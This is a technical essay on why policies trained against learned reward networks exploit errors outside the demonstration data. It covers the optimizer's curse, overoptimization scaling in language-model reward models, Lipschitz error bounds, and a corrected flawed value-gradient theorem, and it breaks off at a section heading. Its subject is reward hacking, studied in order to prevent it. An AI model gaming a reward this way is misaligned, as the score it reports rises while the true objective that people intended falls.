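# Lipschitz constraints, gradient penalties and negative sampling for learned rewards outside their training data

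## How a policy comes to exploit a learned reward outside its data

Inverse reinforcement learning is the problem of working out, from recordings of a demonstrator, which goal would explain the behaviour. The goal is expressed as a reward function, which in current work is usually a reward network, a neural network that maps a state, or a state and an action, to a number. A second algorithm then trains a controller to make that number as large as possible. But a reward network returns a number for every input of the right shape, including situations that never occur in the recordings. The number can be badly wrong there, and if it is too high, training will tend to push the controller towards those situations.

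Researchers have tried several remedies that act on the reward network. Spectral normalization rescales the network's weight matrices so that no layer increases the distance between two inputs. A gradient penalty raises the training loss wherever the network's output changes steeply with its input. Negative sampling trains the network to give low values to states or actions outside the demonstrations. Whether any of these works depends on how the problem arises.

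### States, policies and returns

Reinforcement learning describes a task as a Markov decision process. At each time step the environment is in some state $s$ (the joint angles of a robot arm, say, or the picture on a game screen), the agent takes an action $a$, and the environment moves to a new state, possibly with some randomness. A policy $\pi$ gives the probability of each action in each state. A reward function $R$ gives a number for each step, and the return of a trajectory is the discounted sum

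$$R(s_0,a_0)+\gamma R(s_1,a_1)+\gamma^2 R(s_2,a_2)+\dots$$

where the discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Ordinary reinforcement learning takes $R$ as given and searches for the policy with the highest expected return.

For many tasks nobody can write $R$ down, but an expert can show good behaviour through demonstrations, which are recorded trajectories. *CLARE* (Yue, Wang and colleagues, 2023) defines offline inverse reinforcement learning as a setting in which the algorithm has a fixed dataset, cannot act in the environment and receives no reward signal. *SR-Reward* (Azad, Padar and colleagues, 2025) adds that the algorithm cannot query the expert. These restrictions suit healthcare and driving, where trial and error is dangerous and existing recordings are plentiful.

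A standard way of learning the reward, maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning, solves

$$\min_{r}\Big(\max_{\pi}\ \alpha H(\pi)+\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r(s,a)]\Big)-\mathbb{E}_{\text{expert}}[r(s,a)]+\psi(r).$$

The inner maximization finds the best policy for the current reward $r$, with a bonus $\alpha H(\pi)$ for keeping its actions random. The outer minimization then raises $r$ where the expert goes and lowers it where that policy goes, while $\psi$ constrains the reward. Computing the term $\mathbb{E}_{\pi}$ requires knowing which states the policy reaches. The straightforward way to find out is to run the policy, which is not allowed in the offline setting.

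The learned return of a trajectory is its score under the reward network, and the true return is its score under the task's real reward. A policy exploits the learned reward when the learned return rises during training while the true return stalls or falls. The support is the region of states and actions that the training data cover, and an off-support state lies outside it.

### What the training loss leaves open

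In a simple example, states are points on a line. The dataset contains the expert's state, $x=0$, with label 1, and a comparison state, $x=-1$, with label 0. The function $r(x)=1+x$ fits both labels exactly, but at $x=5$, which is not in the dataset, it gives a reward of 6, six times the reward at the expert's state.

The data neither support nor contradict that 6. The training loss is a sum over data points, so any two functions that agree at $0$ and $-1$ have the same loss, whatever their values elsewhere. Adding $c\,x(x+1)$, which is zero at both data points, to $1+x$ changes the value at $x=5$ to $6+30c$, which can be any number depending on $c$. Functions that a small neural network can represent exactly also disagree at $x=5$. Both $1-\max(0,-x)$ and $1-|x|$ fit the two labels, but the first gives 1 there and the second gives $-4$. Yue and colleagues use the term "reward extrapolation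 error" for the resulting failure outside the data.

(This is a different problem from reward ambiguity, the fact that the same behaviour can be optimal under many reward functions. Ambiguity would remain even if the demonstrations covered every state.)

Which of the perfect fits a trained network ends up computing depends on its architecture, its starting weights and the optimizer. For the most common architecture there is a theorem about what happens far out. A ReLU unit computes $\max(0,t)$: it passes a positive input through unchanged and returns zero for a negative one. Fix for every unit whether it is on or off, and all that remains of the network is a chain of matrix multiplications and additions, which is to say an affine function, a tilted plane. The on-off patterns cut the input space into finitely many convex regions, each with its own plane. Now move away from the origin along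 a ray through some point $x$. Since the regions are finite in number and convex, the ray must at some distance enter a region that it never leaves again, and from there on

$$r(tx)=at+b$$

for fixed $a$ and $b$. The network continues in a straight line. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved this as a lemma and drew the consequence for classifiers. Under a mild condition on the weights, for almost every direction, the network's confidence in some class tends to 1 as the input moves outward.

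If the reward network has a linear output layer, the learned reward goes to plus or minus infinity along the ray unless $a$ is zero. Using a classifier's output as the reward is hardly safer. The classifier's confidence approaches certainty far from the data, and the theorem does not determine whether it will predict "expert" or "not expert" there.

The result strictly applies only to unbounded inputs. Pixel values lie between 0 and 1 and joint angles have limits, so a real task may not include the infinite stretch of the ray. These limits give only limited protection, because plain ReLU networks trained by gradient descent converge to the straight line over a short distance, and the example went wrong within five units. Hein and colleagues also show that the straight line is a property of the architecture. Radial basis function networks, which add up bell-shaped bumps centred on the training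 points, drift towards equal confidence in all classes. Fitted to the two labels above with bumps of width about one, such a network would output nearly zero at $x=5$.

Evidence suggests that large networks often behave better than the straight-line account implies. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, trained image and text models on eight datasets and tested them on inputs increasingly unlike the training data, such as corrupted photographs, sketches in place of photographs, and reviews from a different source. As the inputs became stranger, the predictions drifted towards a constant, close to the single best guess a model could make without seeing the input. The researchers propose that unfamiliar inputs line up poorly with the directions the weight matrices have learned to pick out, so the signal shrinks from layer to layer until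 the network's constant bias terms dominate the output.

For a reward trained by squared error on equal numbers of 1 and 0 labels, that constant would be 0.5. An unvisited state would get a middling reward, so a policy would have no reason to leave the expert's neighbourhood for it. The two results are compatible because Hein and colleagues let inputs grow without limit, whereas the theory in Kang and colleagues confines them to a ball of radius one. But the drift is not reliable protection. Kang and colleagues measured a tendency averaged over whole datasets, and their exceptions include adversarial inputs, which somebody has searched for to mislead the network. A policy in training also searches for inputs that the learned reward scores highly, so it may find exceptions too.

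### Why maximization finds the errors that are too high

A policy that maximizes a learned reward tends to choose states whose reward is overestimated, even if the reward network has no bias off the support. Suppose a thousand unvisited states all have a true reward of 0, and the network's outputs for them are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The largest output is on average about 3.2, and a maximizing policy goes for the state that has it. With only ten states, the largest output would average about 1.5, so the overestimate grows as the policy searches more states.

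The general statement takes one line. If $\hat r_i$ is the estimated reward of option $i$, then

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max_i \hat r_i\big]\ \ge\ \max_i \mathbb{E}[\hat r_i],$$

even if every single estimate is unbiased. *Optimizer's Information Criterion* (2023) derives the mirror image for minimization from Jensen's inequality. Decision theorists call the effect the optimizer's curse, a term that *Valuing Winners* (2026) traces to Smith and Winkler in 2006. Errors on the low side have no comparable effect. A policy simply stays away from a state whose reward is too low, and loses at most an opportunity.

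The curse is worst off the support. Training fits the learned reward at the data points, so its errors are small there but may be large elsewhere. Suppose a hundred well-covered states have errors with standard deviation 0.1, a hundred off-support states have errors with standard deviation 1, and all of them have the same true reward. The highest-scoring covered state will be overestimated by about 0.25 and the highest-scoring off-support state by about 2.5, so the highest-scoring state overall will nearly always be off the support.

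Selection of this sort does not yet amount to exploitation, though. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, work through the case where the learned reward $\hat X$ equals the true reward $X$ plus independent noise $Z$. With both normally distributed, the true reward to expect from an option with learned reward $\hat x$ is

$$\mathbb{E}[X\mid \hat X=\hat x]=\mathbb{E}[X]+\big(\hat x-\mathbb{E}[X]-\mathbb{E}[Z]\big)\,\frac{\operatorname{Var}(X)}{\operatorname{Var}(X)+\operatorname{Var}(Z)}.$$

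If the true reward and the noise both have mean zero and their variances are equal, the expected true reward is 3 when the learned reward is 6, and 2 when the learned reward is 4. As long as the noise has this form, more optimization always helps somewhat, so a decline in the true return must have another cause.

Their experiments show that it does turn downward. The setting was language models, where the state is a prompt and the action a whole response, and the learned reward came from comparisons between responses instead of demonstrations. A reward model with 6 billion parameters stood in for human judgment and so defined the true reward. Smaller models, of 3 million to 3 billion parameters, learned to imitate it from synthetic comparisons. Gao and colleagues then optimized against these fixed copies, either by reinforcement learning or by best-of-$n$ sampling, which draws $n$ responses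 and keeps the one with the highest learned reward. They measured how far the optimized policy had moved from the starting policy by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions, and wrote $d$ for its square root. The true reward followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta\log d),$$

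with $\alpha$ and $\beta$ fitted separately for each method. Both curves rise and then fall. Setting the derivatives to zero puts the peaks at $d=\alpha/2\beta$ and $d=e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$. Everything beyond the peak is exploitation, and a larger $\beta$ brings it on sooner.

Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to responses leaving the region where the reward model had training data. They use answer length as an example. If longer answers were better throughout the training data, the model may reward length without limit, even though longer answers stop being better at some point. This is the same problem as with $r(x)=1+x$, except that $x$ now counts words instead of metres. The attribution is their interpretation of the curves, and they did not measure it separately.

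How much optimization is safe should depend on how much data went into the reward, and the 2022 experiments found no clean rule for that. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, have since proposed one. In their model each possible response has an independent true reward with standard deviation $\sigma$, the data consist of $M$ comparisons, each prompt admits a fraction $p$ of all responses, and the policy may move at most a KL divergence of $K$ from its starting point. No policy can then gain more than

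$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

over the starting policy. The second term in the minimum comes from a simple observation. A response that appears in no comparison has the same expected true reward whatever the data turn out to be, so moving probability onto it gains nothing on average, however high its learned reward. It follows that $K$ should grow like the logarithm of the amount of data, which is slow. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million roughly doubles the useful budget. In tests with a 70-billion-parameter model as the true reward and up to 300,000 comparisons, the predicted form explained 97 to 99 percent of the variance. The independence assumption is severe, since it rules out any generalization from one response to a similar one, and for demonstrations of continuous control nobody should expect the formula to carry over as it stands.

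### Frozen rewards and retrained ones

So far the reward has been frozen while the policy trains against it. Many imitation methods instead keep updating the reward as the policy changes. They derive it from the output of a discriminator, a classifier trained to tell expert data from policy data. In the example, a policy that has moved to $x=5$ adds a training point there with the label 0. The function $1+x$ no longer fits the data, and a network that joins the three points with straight lines now peaks at $x=0$, where the expert was.

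This correction requires the policy to visit $x=5$ before anyone learns that the reward there was wrong, and offline inverse reinforcement learning does not allow such visits. Retraining also corrects the reward only where the policy has been. Another function through the same three points could have a peak of 3 at $x=2$, and that error would remain until the policy found it.

*Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) provides the clearest comparison of the two regimes. Its agents learned to play nine Atari games without access to the game score. The reward network learned from comparisons between clips of play lasting under two seconds, including new comparisons of the agent's latest behaviour throughout training. The researchers then froze the reward network from the most successful run of each game and trained a new agent from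 scratch against it. The new agent did not do significantly better than the original in any game, and it did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. In those three games, the training curves (one run per game) show the learned return climbing while the game score collapses.

These reward networks had already guided one agent to good play. Presumably they were accurate along the first agent's route through the game, and the second agent took a different one. If so, success during joint training is no evidence that the finished reward is safe to reuse. Ibarz and colleagues found persistent exploitation only with frozen rewards, but even with retraining, the learned return sometimes rose for a while as the score dropped, especially when the labels were noisy. *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering* (Singh, Yang and colleagues, 2019) describes the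 same weakness in task-success classifiers used as rewards for robots.

The Atari result may not carry over to discriminators. The Atari comparisons reflected which clip was really better, so each round of retraining added true information about the new states. A discriminator is retrained without such judgments, with everything the policy does labeled non-expert, whether good or bad.

Retraining may not remove all of the damage either. Gao and colleagues used their reinforcement learning curve to calculate the effect of splitting the same total distance $d$ into $k$ rounds and training a new reward model for each. If $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay constant across rounds and distances add up, the true reward improves by $\beta d\log k$, but the losses from ordinary noise, which they take $\alpha$ to capture, are unchanged. They derived this result and did not test it experimentally.

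### What a test of exploitation needs

A good score at the end of training is not enough to show that a remedy curbs exploitation. The experiment has to keep the learned reward frozen, since otherwise retraining the reward may explain a good result. It also has to increase the optimization pressure, in training steps or in the $n$ of best-of-$n$, until true return falls or the budget runs out. A single measurement at low pressure cannot distinguish a sound reward from one under which true return will fall with further optimization. The experimenter then has to plot learned and true return together against that pressure.

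The learned-return and true-return curves are each of little use alone. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) notes that optimizing a fixed learned reward almost always raises the learned score, so a rising learned return shows only that the optimizer works. A higher true return shows better imitation, but this may come from steadier training or a closer fit on the support rather than from any change off the support. The test also counts only if the learned return rises. If a remedy makes the reward so flat that the policy cannot increase it, the true return will not collapse, but only because the policy was never under optimization pressure.

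A table can show all of this for the one-dimensional example. Let the true reward be $1-|x|$, which agrees with both labels, and let the frozen reward be $1+x$. The agent starts at $x=0$, moves right one unit per step, then stops and stays there. The discount factor is $\gamma=0.9$. More training lets the agent move further before it stops.

| Where the policy stops | Learned return | True return |
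|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| 1 | 19.0 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 27.1 | −7.1 |
| 3 | 34.4 | −14.4 |
| 4 | 41.0 | −21.0 |
| 5 | 46.9 | −26.9 |

The two columns share a scale because the example was built that way. Real learned rewards have an arbitrary scale and zero point, so *Revisiting Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020) calls a naive comparison of learned and true reward values meaningless. It instead compares policies by their value under the true reward. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) treats the gap between the two curves as the degree of over-optimization, but in the experiments it draws on, Gao and colleagues had first recentred and recalibrated the scores. Without such a step, only the direction of each curve can be interpreted.

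Optimization pressure also has to be measured carefully. Best-of-$n$ sampling has a KL divergence of $\log n-(n-1)/n$, about 6 for a thousand samples and 10 for sixty thousand, whereas reinforcement learning needs a much larger divergence for the same improvement. Two reward networks can therefore be compared at equal divergence only if the same optimizer was used on both. Finally, a clean test requires knowing the true reward, so such tests are limited to simulators, games with a score, and set-ups in which a large model replaces the human judge.

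## What a limit on slope implies about unvisited states

In the one-dimensional example, the reward $1+x+x(x+1)$ fits both labels but rises from 1 at $x=0$ to 36 at $x=5$, an average slope of 7. Limiting the slope rules out functions this steep. Spectral normalization and gradient penalties are two ways to impose such a limit. A short calculation shows what the limit guarantees about an unvisited state, whichever method imposes it.

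### Global and local limits

A function $f$ is Lipschitz continuous with constant $K$, or $K$-Lipschitz, if

$$|f(x)-f(x')|\le K\,d(x,x')$$

for every pair of inputs, where $d$ is a distance. The smallest $K$ that works is the function's Lipschitz constant. The reward $1+x$ has constant 1. The function $x^2$ has no constant on the whole line, because it keeps getting steeper, but it has constant 10 between $-1$ and 5. A ReLU network always has a constant, since it consists of finitely many tilted planes and one of them is the steepest. For a reward network, then, the only issue is how large the constant is.

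Differentiable functions allow a simpler test. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, a survey by Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026), states that the Lipschitz constant equals the largest norm of the gradient on a convex domain, meaning one that contains the straight line between any two of its points. The equality can fail when the domain has gaps. Suppose the data form two clusters, one around $x=-1$ and one around $x=0$, and the reward is 0 throughout the left cluster and 1 throughout the right one. The reward's gradient is zero at every data point, but the reward rises by 1 between the clusters, and the gradients at the data points don't show how steeply.

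The definition above is global. Blondé, Strasser and Kalousis (2020), in *Lipschitzness Is All You Need to Tame Off-Policy Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, also use a local version, in which $f$ is locally $k$-Lipschitz on a region if every point of the region has a neighbourhood where the inequality holds with constant $k$. They study imitation with a discriminator that keeps training alongside the policy, and they use the local version because a constraint applied to batches of samples cannot ensure the inequality elsewhere. The local version is much weaker for off-support states. A local limit around $x=-1$ and $x=0$ does not bound $f(5)$, because the limit would have to hold all the way from the data to $x=5$.

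It also matters whether the slope limit applies to the reward or to the discriminator it is computed from. For a discriminator with output $D$ between 0 and 1, a common reward is $-\log(1-D)$, whose slope is the slope of $D$ divided by $1-D$. If $D$ has slope $k$, the reward has slope $2k$ where $D=0.5$ and $100k$ where $D=0.99$. The alternative reward $\log D$ has the same problem near $D=0$. Blondé and colleagues argue that $-\log(1-D)$ stays well behaved in practice, because the discriminator scores the agent near 0 at the start of training and near 0.5 at the end. This argument assumes that the discriminator keeps learning. Once it is frozen, a policy can move to states where $D$ is close to 1, and there the reward can be far steeper than the discriminator.

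### How wrong the reward can be at a given distance

Let $\hat r$ be the learned reward, with constant $L$, and let $r^*$ be a reference true reward, with constant $L^*$. Suppose they differ by at most $e$ on the data. Take an unvisited state $x$ whose nearest data point $x'$ lies at distance $d$. The error at $x$ cannot exceed the change in $\hat r$ on the way to $x'$, plus the error at $x'$, plus the change in $r^*$ on the way back:

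$$|\hat r(x)-r^*(x)|\le|\hat r(x)-\hat r(x')|+|\hat r(x')-r^*(x')|+|r^*(x')-r^*(x)|\le(L+L^*)\,d+e.$$

In the example, the learned reward is $1+x$ and the true reward is $1-|x|$. Both have Lipschitz constant 1, and they agree on the data, so $e=0$. At $x=5$, five units from the expert's state, the bound allows an error of 10. The actual error is $6-(-4)=10$, so no tighter bound is possible without further assumptions.

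The same reasoning covers whole trajectories. If the policy is at distance $d_t$ from the data at step $t$, its learned and true returns differ by at most

$$\frac{e}{1-\gamma}+(L+L^*)\sum_{t\ge 0}\gamma^t d_t .$$

For the policy that walks to $x=5$ and stays there, with $\gamma=0.9$, the sum is 36.9 and the bound is 73.7. Up to rounding, the bound equals the gap between the policy's learned return of 46.9 and its true return of −26.9. If the policy never gets further than $D_{\max}$ from the data, the gap is at most $((L+L^*)D_{\max}+e)/(1-\gamma)$. With $\gamma=0.99$, this bound is a hundred times the largest possible error in a single step.

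Bounds of this kind are usually very loose. *On Training in Imagination* (2026) tested a similar bound that adds a term for errors in a learned model of the environment. The bound held in every test case, but its median ratio to the real gap in returns was about 29 on one benchmark and 286 on the other. Part of the reason must be that a worst-case bound assumes that all errors point the same way, whereas errors along an ordinary trajectory partly cancel. A policy that exploits the errors steers toward states where they do not cancel, so its gap in returns may well be closer to the bound, as in the example.

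### The limit allows errors in both directions

The bound restricts the size of the error and leaves its direction open. If all that is known of a function is its constant $L$ and its values at some data points $x'$, then, as Gottesman, Asadi and colleagues (2021), in *Coarse-Grained Smoothness for RL in Metric Spaces*, set out, its value at $x$ must lie between

$$\max_{x'}\big[f(x')-L\,d(x,x')\big]\quad\text{and}\quad\min_{x'}\big[f(x')+L\,d(x,x')\big].$$

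With the two labels of the example and $L=1$, the ceiling at $x=5$ is 6, the smaller of $1+5$ and $0+6$. The floor is −4, the larger of $1-5$ and $0-6$. The reward $1+x$ reaches the ceiling and $1-|x|$ reaches the floor. Both rewards fit the data equally well and have the same Lipschitz constant, so a constraint on slope does not favor the one that keeps the policy near the labeled states.

Exploration algorithms deliberately assume that an unvisited state may be as good as the ceiling allows, and they visit it to find out. If the state turns out to be worse, they still learn from the visit. A policy trained against a frozen reward that happens to lie near the ceiling also seeks out such states, but nobody corrects the reward afterwards. One could instead use the floor as the reward, which in the example would give exactly $1-|x|$, but this means choosing to be pessimistic as well as limiting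 the slope.

### Why a smaller constant may change nothing

Lowering $L$ reduces the ceiling at $x=5$ but still allows a higher reward there than at the expert's state. With $L=0.2$, the reward can rise by only 0.2 between the comparison state and the expert's state, although their labels are 0 and 1. The best fit in squared error gives them 0.4 and 0.6. The ceiling at $x=5$ drops from 6 to 1.6, which is still well above the expert's 0.6.

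| Limit $L$ | Reward at $x=-1$ | Reward at $x=0$ (expert) | Ceiling at $x=5$ | Excess over expert ÷ gap between labelled states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 16 | 15 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 6 | 5 |
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 1.6 | 5 |
| 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.61 | 5 |

Going from $L=3$ to $L=1$ helps, because the reward can still fit both labels and has less room to grow beyond them. Below $L=1$, the ceiling and the gap shrink together. At $L=0.2$, the function that reaches the ceiling is $0.6+0.2x$, which equals $0.2(1+x)+0.4$. Multiplying a reward by a positive number scales every policy's return by the same factor, and adding a constant to every step of an endless task adds the same amount to every return, so neither changes the ranking of policies. A policy trained against $0.6+0.2x$ therefore walks to $x=5$ as readily as before and earns the same true return of −26.9. Its learned return there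 falls from 46.9 to 13.4, so anyone who judged the remedy by learned return would wrongly think it had worked.

In general, the reward needs a slope of at least $m/b$ to separate an expert state from a comparison state at distance $b$ by a margin $m$. At distance $d$ from the expert state, that slope allows the reward to exceed the expert's by $m\,d/b$, unless closer data points reduce the maximum. As a fraction of the margin, the possible excess is then at least $d/b$, whatever the value of $L$. A limit on slope can therefore remove spikes that are steeper than the data require, but it cannot stop the reward from continuing to rise beyond the expert state at the slope needed for the margin.

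Scale does matter once the objective contains a term that does not shrink along with the reward, such as the entropy bonus $\alpha H(\pi)$ in maximum entropy methods. Suppose the policy makes a single choice between the expert's state and $x=5$, with $\alpha=1$. The optimal policy picks each option with probability proportional to $e^{r/\alpha}$. Under $1+x$ the rewards are 1 and 6, so the policy picks $x=5$ about 99 percent of the time. Under $0.6+0.2x$ the rewards differ by 1 instead of 5, and the figure drops to 73 percent. But the policy also distinguishes less sharply between states where the data are informative. In a choice between the expert's state and the comparison state, the probability of picking the expert's state falls from 73 percent to 55. Dividing the reward by five has the same effect as multiplying $\alpha$ by five, which an experimenter could have done directly.

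The effect of a fixed penalty also depends on the scale of the reward. If we subtract 2 at $x=5$, that state still scores higher than the expert under the first reward (4 against 1) but lower under the second (−0.4 against 0.6). An experiment that combines a slope limit with such a penalty should therefore scale the penalty to the reward. Otherwise, its results can't separate the effect of smoothing the reward from the effect of shrinking it.

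The added constant is no longer harmless when episodes can end early. An agent can do well just by staying alive if every step earns a positive reward, and it gains by ending the episode quickly if every step earns a negative one. Blondé and colleagues discuss both effects under the name survival bias. A slope limit that raises the low label from 0 to 0.4 may therefore change behaviour in a walking task where a fall ends the episode, for reasons unrelated to unvisited states.

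### Distances, units and rewards that jump

So far distance has meant distance along a line, but a robot's state is a list of numbers, and the distance between two lists can be measured in several ways. The Lipschitz constant depends on which measure is used, so a stated constant means little without it. Luo and colleagues include the choice of distance in their definitions. The simulated Humanoid robot, a standard test task, has a state of 376 numbers. A reward equal to their sum has a Lipschitz constant of 1 if distance is the sum of the absolute differences, about 19.4 if it is the ordinary Euclidean distance, and 376 if it is the largest single difference.

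Units have the same effect. A limit of 1 per centimetre is a limit of 100 per metre. In practice the units often come from normalization, which divides each input by its standard deviation in the data. If a joint angle has a standard deviation of only 0.01 radians in the expert's data, a slope limit of 1 after normalization permits a slope of 100 per radian in that direction. The limit is therefore loosest in the directions where the demonstrations contain the least information. Without normalization, though, an input with a large numerical range can dominate the distance. In their 2020 experiments, Blondé and colleagues did not use running normalization in the discriminator because it mostly lowered imitation scores. They did not test whether it affects exploitation.

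Rescaling coordinates cannot fix a distance that ignores the environment. Gottesman and colleagues point out that two points on either side of a maze wall may be a centimetre apart, although the agent needs many steps to get from one to the other. *Metrics and continuity in reinforcement learning* (2021) argues more generally that a distance useful for generalization must in some sense reflect how the environment behaves. This is hard to achieve for a reward network that reads camera images, because an image of a glass standing on the edge of a table differs in few pixels from an image of a glass tipping over the edge.

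The tipping glass also shows why $L^*$ may be infinite. When a task rewards reaching a goal, the reward jumps at the goal's edge, and Gottesman and colleagues consider such rewards typical of navigation and robotics. Falls and contacts produce similar jumps. The reward is more plausibly smooth in the action alone. *Policy Regularization on Globally Accessible States in Cross-Dynamics Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists the action terms in the rewards of common benchmarks and finds their coefficients small next to the maximum reward. The same paper considers a grid world in which entering a lava cell gives a reward of −100 while the best possible episode totals 1, and its performance guarantee becomes weak there. Between a lava cell and a neighbouring safe cell, the reward changes by about 100 per unit of distance.

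A jump in the correct reward can also make that reward impossible to represent under the limit. If the comparison state is moved to $x=0.1$ and is a fall, with label 0, a reward with $L=1$ can separate standing from falling by only 0.1. The best fit is then 0.55 for standing and 0.45 for falling, even though the data contain both cases. Fitting the labels exactly requires a slope of 10, but the same limit applies across the whole input space, so raising it to 10 also raises the ceiling at $x=5$ to 49.

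Part of the guarantee can still hold for a reward that jumps, if slopes are measured only between points that are far enough apart. Gottesman and colleagues define a coarse-grained constant $L_\alpha$ as the steepest average slope between points at least $\alpha$ apart. They apply it to the optimal action value, the return available after a given action, but it can also be applied to rewards. A reward that always lies between 0 and 1 has $L_\alpha\le 1/\alpha$, however abruptly it jumps. For any state at distance $d\ge\alpha$ from the data, the error bound then holds with $L_\alpha$ in place of $L^*$. In their 2021 experiment, an agent swam against a current towards a goal, using an exploration algorithm that takes a Lipschitz constant as an input. The true constant was infinite, but the algorithm did best with a value near 1, which matched the coarse-grained slope, and explored too much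 when the value was large. The task's real reward was available throughout, so the experiment gives no evidence about learned rewards.

### Which true reward the bound refers to

The quantities $e$ and $L^*$ depend on a reference reward, which the demonstrations do not uniquely determine because of reward ambiguity. The labels 1 and 0 in the example show where a state came from, and we can treat them as rewards in the error bound only because the example was built so that the labels match the reference reward. Blondé and colleagues call recovering the expert's reward an ill-posed objective, so their method uses a substitute.

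Scale is one source of the ambiguity. Another is that, for any bounded function $\Phi$ of the state, adding $\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$ to the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$ leaves the optimal policies unchanged. In the discounted sum along a trajectory, these terms cancel in pairs, leaving only $-\Phi(s_0)$, which depends on the starting state and not on the policy. But $\Phi$ can be arbitrarily steep, so the new reward can have an arbitrarily large Lipschitz constant. The expert's behavior therefore places no upper limit on $L^*$. Outside a simulator, the value of $L^*$ has to be assumed and cannot be checked against the data.

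### Does a smooth reward make a smooth value function?

Many algorithms train the policy to increase an estimate of the action value $Q^\pi(s,a)$ rather than training it directly on the reward. The action value is the expected return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following the policy $\pi$ afterwards. A sharp peak in the reward can produce a sharp peak in $Q^\pi$, which makes training unstable. Blondé and colleagues offer a theorem to explain why limiting the reward's slope helps.

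The theorem assumes a deterministic environment, $s'=f(s,a)$, and a deterministic policy, $a=\mu(s)$, both differentiable. The number $A$ is an upper limit on the norm of the Jacobian of $f$, the matrix of its partial derivatives, and $B$ is the same for $\mu$. Let $C=A^2\max(1,B^2)$, and let the reward have constant $\delta$. Theorem 6.3 in the preprint then states that with $T-t$ steps remaining,

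$$\|\nabla Q\|\le\delta\sqrt{\frac{1-(\gamma^2C)^{T-t}}{1-\gamma^2C}},$$

when $\gamma^2C\neq 1$, and Corollary 6.3.1 gives $\delta/\sqrt{1-\gamma^2C}$ for an endless task with $\gamma^2C<1$.

These bounds are wrong. The gradient of $Q$ is a sum of vectors, one for each future reward. The proof in the fourth version of the preprint cites the triangle inequality to replace the squared length of that sum with the sum of the squared lengths, but the inequality holds for lengths, not their squares. For example, two identical vectors of length 1 add up to a vector of length 2, whose squared length is 4, while their own squared lengths add up to 2. The step would be valid if the vectors were at right angles to each other, but there is no reason to expect that of gradients of successive rewards with respect to the same starting state.

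A very simple environment contradicts the corollary. Let the state never change, so $f(s,a)=s$, let the policy always take the same action, and let the reward be $r=\delta s$. Then $A=1$, $B=0$ and $C=1$, and every assumption holds for $\gamma=0.99$. The value is

$$Q=\delta s\,(1+\gamma+\gamma^2+\dots)=\frac{\delta s}{1-\gamma},$$

with slope $100\delta$. The corollary allows at most $\delta/\sqrt{1-0.9801}$, about $7.1\delta$. The finite version already fails with two steps remaining, where the true slope is $1.99\delta$ and the stated limit is $1.41\delta$.

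The same slip occurs in an earlier lemma, where a change of state affects the next reward both directly and through the policy's response. The journal version (Blondé et al., *Machine Learning*, 2022) contains both steps and the same bounds, numbered differently.

Using the triangle inequality on the lengths themselves, and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality to combine the direct effect with the policy's response, gives

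$$\|\nabla Q\|\le\frac{\delta}{1-\gamma A\sqrt{1+B^2}},$$

provided the denominator is positive. In the counterexample this comes to exactly $100\delta$. Results elsewhere have the same shape. *Off-Policy Interval Estimation with Lipschitz Value Iteration* (2020) proves for policies that ignore the state that the constant of $Q$ is at most the reward's constant divided by one minus $\gamma$ times the constant of the dynamics. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) extends this form to random environments and policies that respond to the state. For tasks of fixed length, *Adaptive Discretization for Episodic Reinforcement Learning in Metric Spaces* (2019) obtains a plain geometric sum for the optimal values. If the dynamics have constant 1, that sum grows in proportion to the number of remaining steps, whereas the faulty theorem has it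 grow with the square root when $\gamma^2C=1$.

The correction also means that a bound exists in fewer cases for an endless task. With $\gamma=0.99$ and $A=1$, the original condition admits every policy with $B$ up to about 1.01, but the corrected one requires $B$ below about 0.14. A change of one unit in the state may then change the action by no more than a seventh of a unit, and ordinary controllers react more strongly than that. The condition on $A$ is even harder to meet, because Blondé and colleagues measure a matrix by the square root of the sum of its squared entries. By that measure, an environment in which nothing moves has $A=\sqrt n$ for a state of $n$ numbers. Measuring matrices by their largest singular value instead gives $A=1$ in that environment, and the corrected derivation still works, but the limit on $B$ remains.

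Over a finite number of steps there is always a bound, $\delta$ times the sum of the powers of $\gamma A\sqrt{1+B^2}$, though it may be extremely large. The qualitative warning from Blondé and colleagues therefore still holds. Where the environment or the policy reacts sharply to small changes, the effects multiply from step to step, and a smooth reward can come with a very steep value function. Their experiments with gradient penalties do not depend on the proof either, although they lose the quantitative explanation it was meant to supply. For tasks outside the corrected condition, *On The Continuity And Smoothness Of The Value Function In Reinforcement Learning* proves under fairly mild assumptions that the value function has a weaker property, Hölder continuity, which means that the values of two states differ by at most a constant times some power of the distance between the states.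 With a power below 1, nearby states still have similar values, but the slope between them can be arbitrarily steep.

Even where the corrected bound applies, it concerns the stability of training, and a stable value function can still lead the policy away from the data. Under the frozen reward $1+x$, with $\gamma=0.9$, the value of staying at $x$ is $10(1+x)$. This function is linear, and therefore smooth, but it increases all the way to $x=5$.

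## How spectral normalization limits slope through the weights

A network's slope depends on its weights, so rescaling the weights can limit it. Miyato, Kataoka and colleagues proposed this in *Spectral Normalization for Generative Adversarial Networks* (2018) for image generation, where one network produces images and a discriminator learns to tell them from real ones. Adversarial imitation has the same structure, with a policy in place of the image generator, so the method carried over directly. Miyato and colleagues constrained the weights because a penalty computed at sampled inputs does not limit the slope outside the data.

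### Singular values and power iteration

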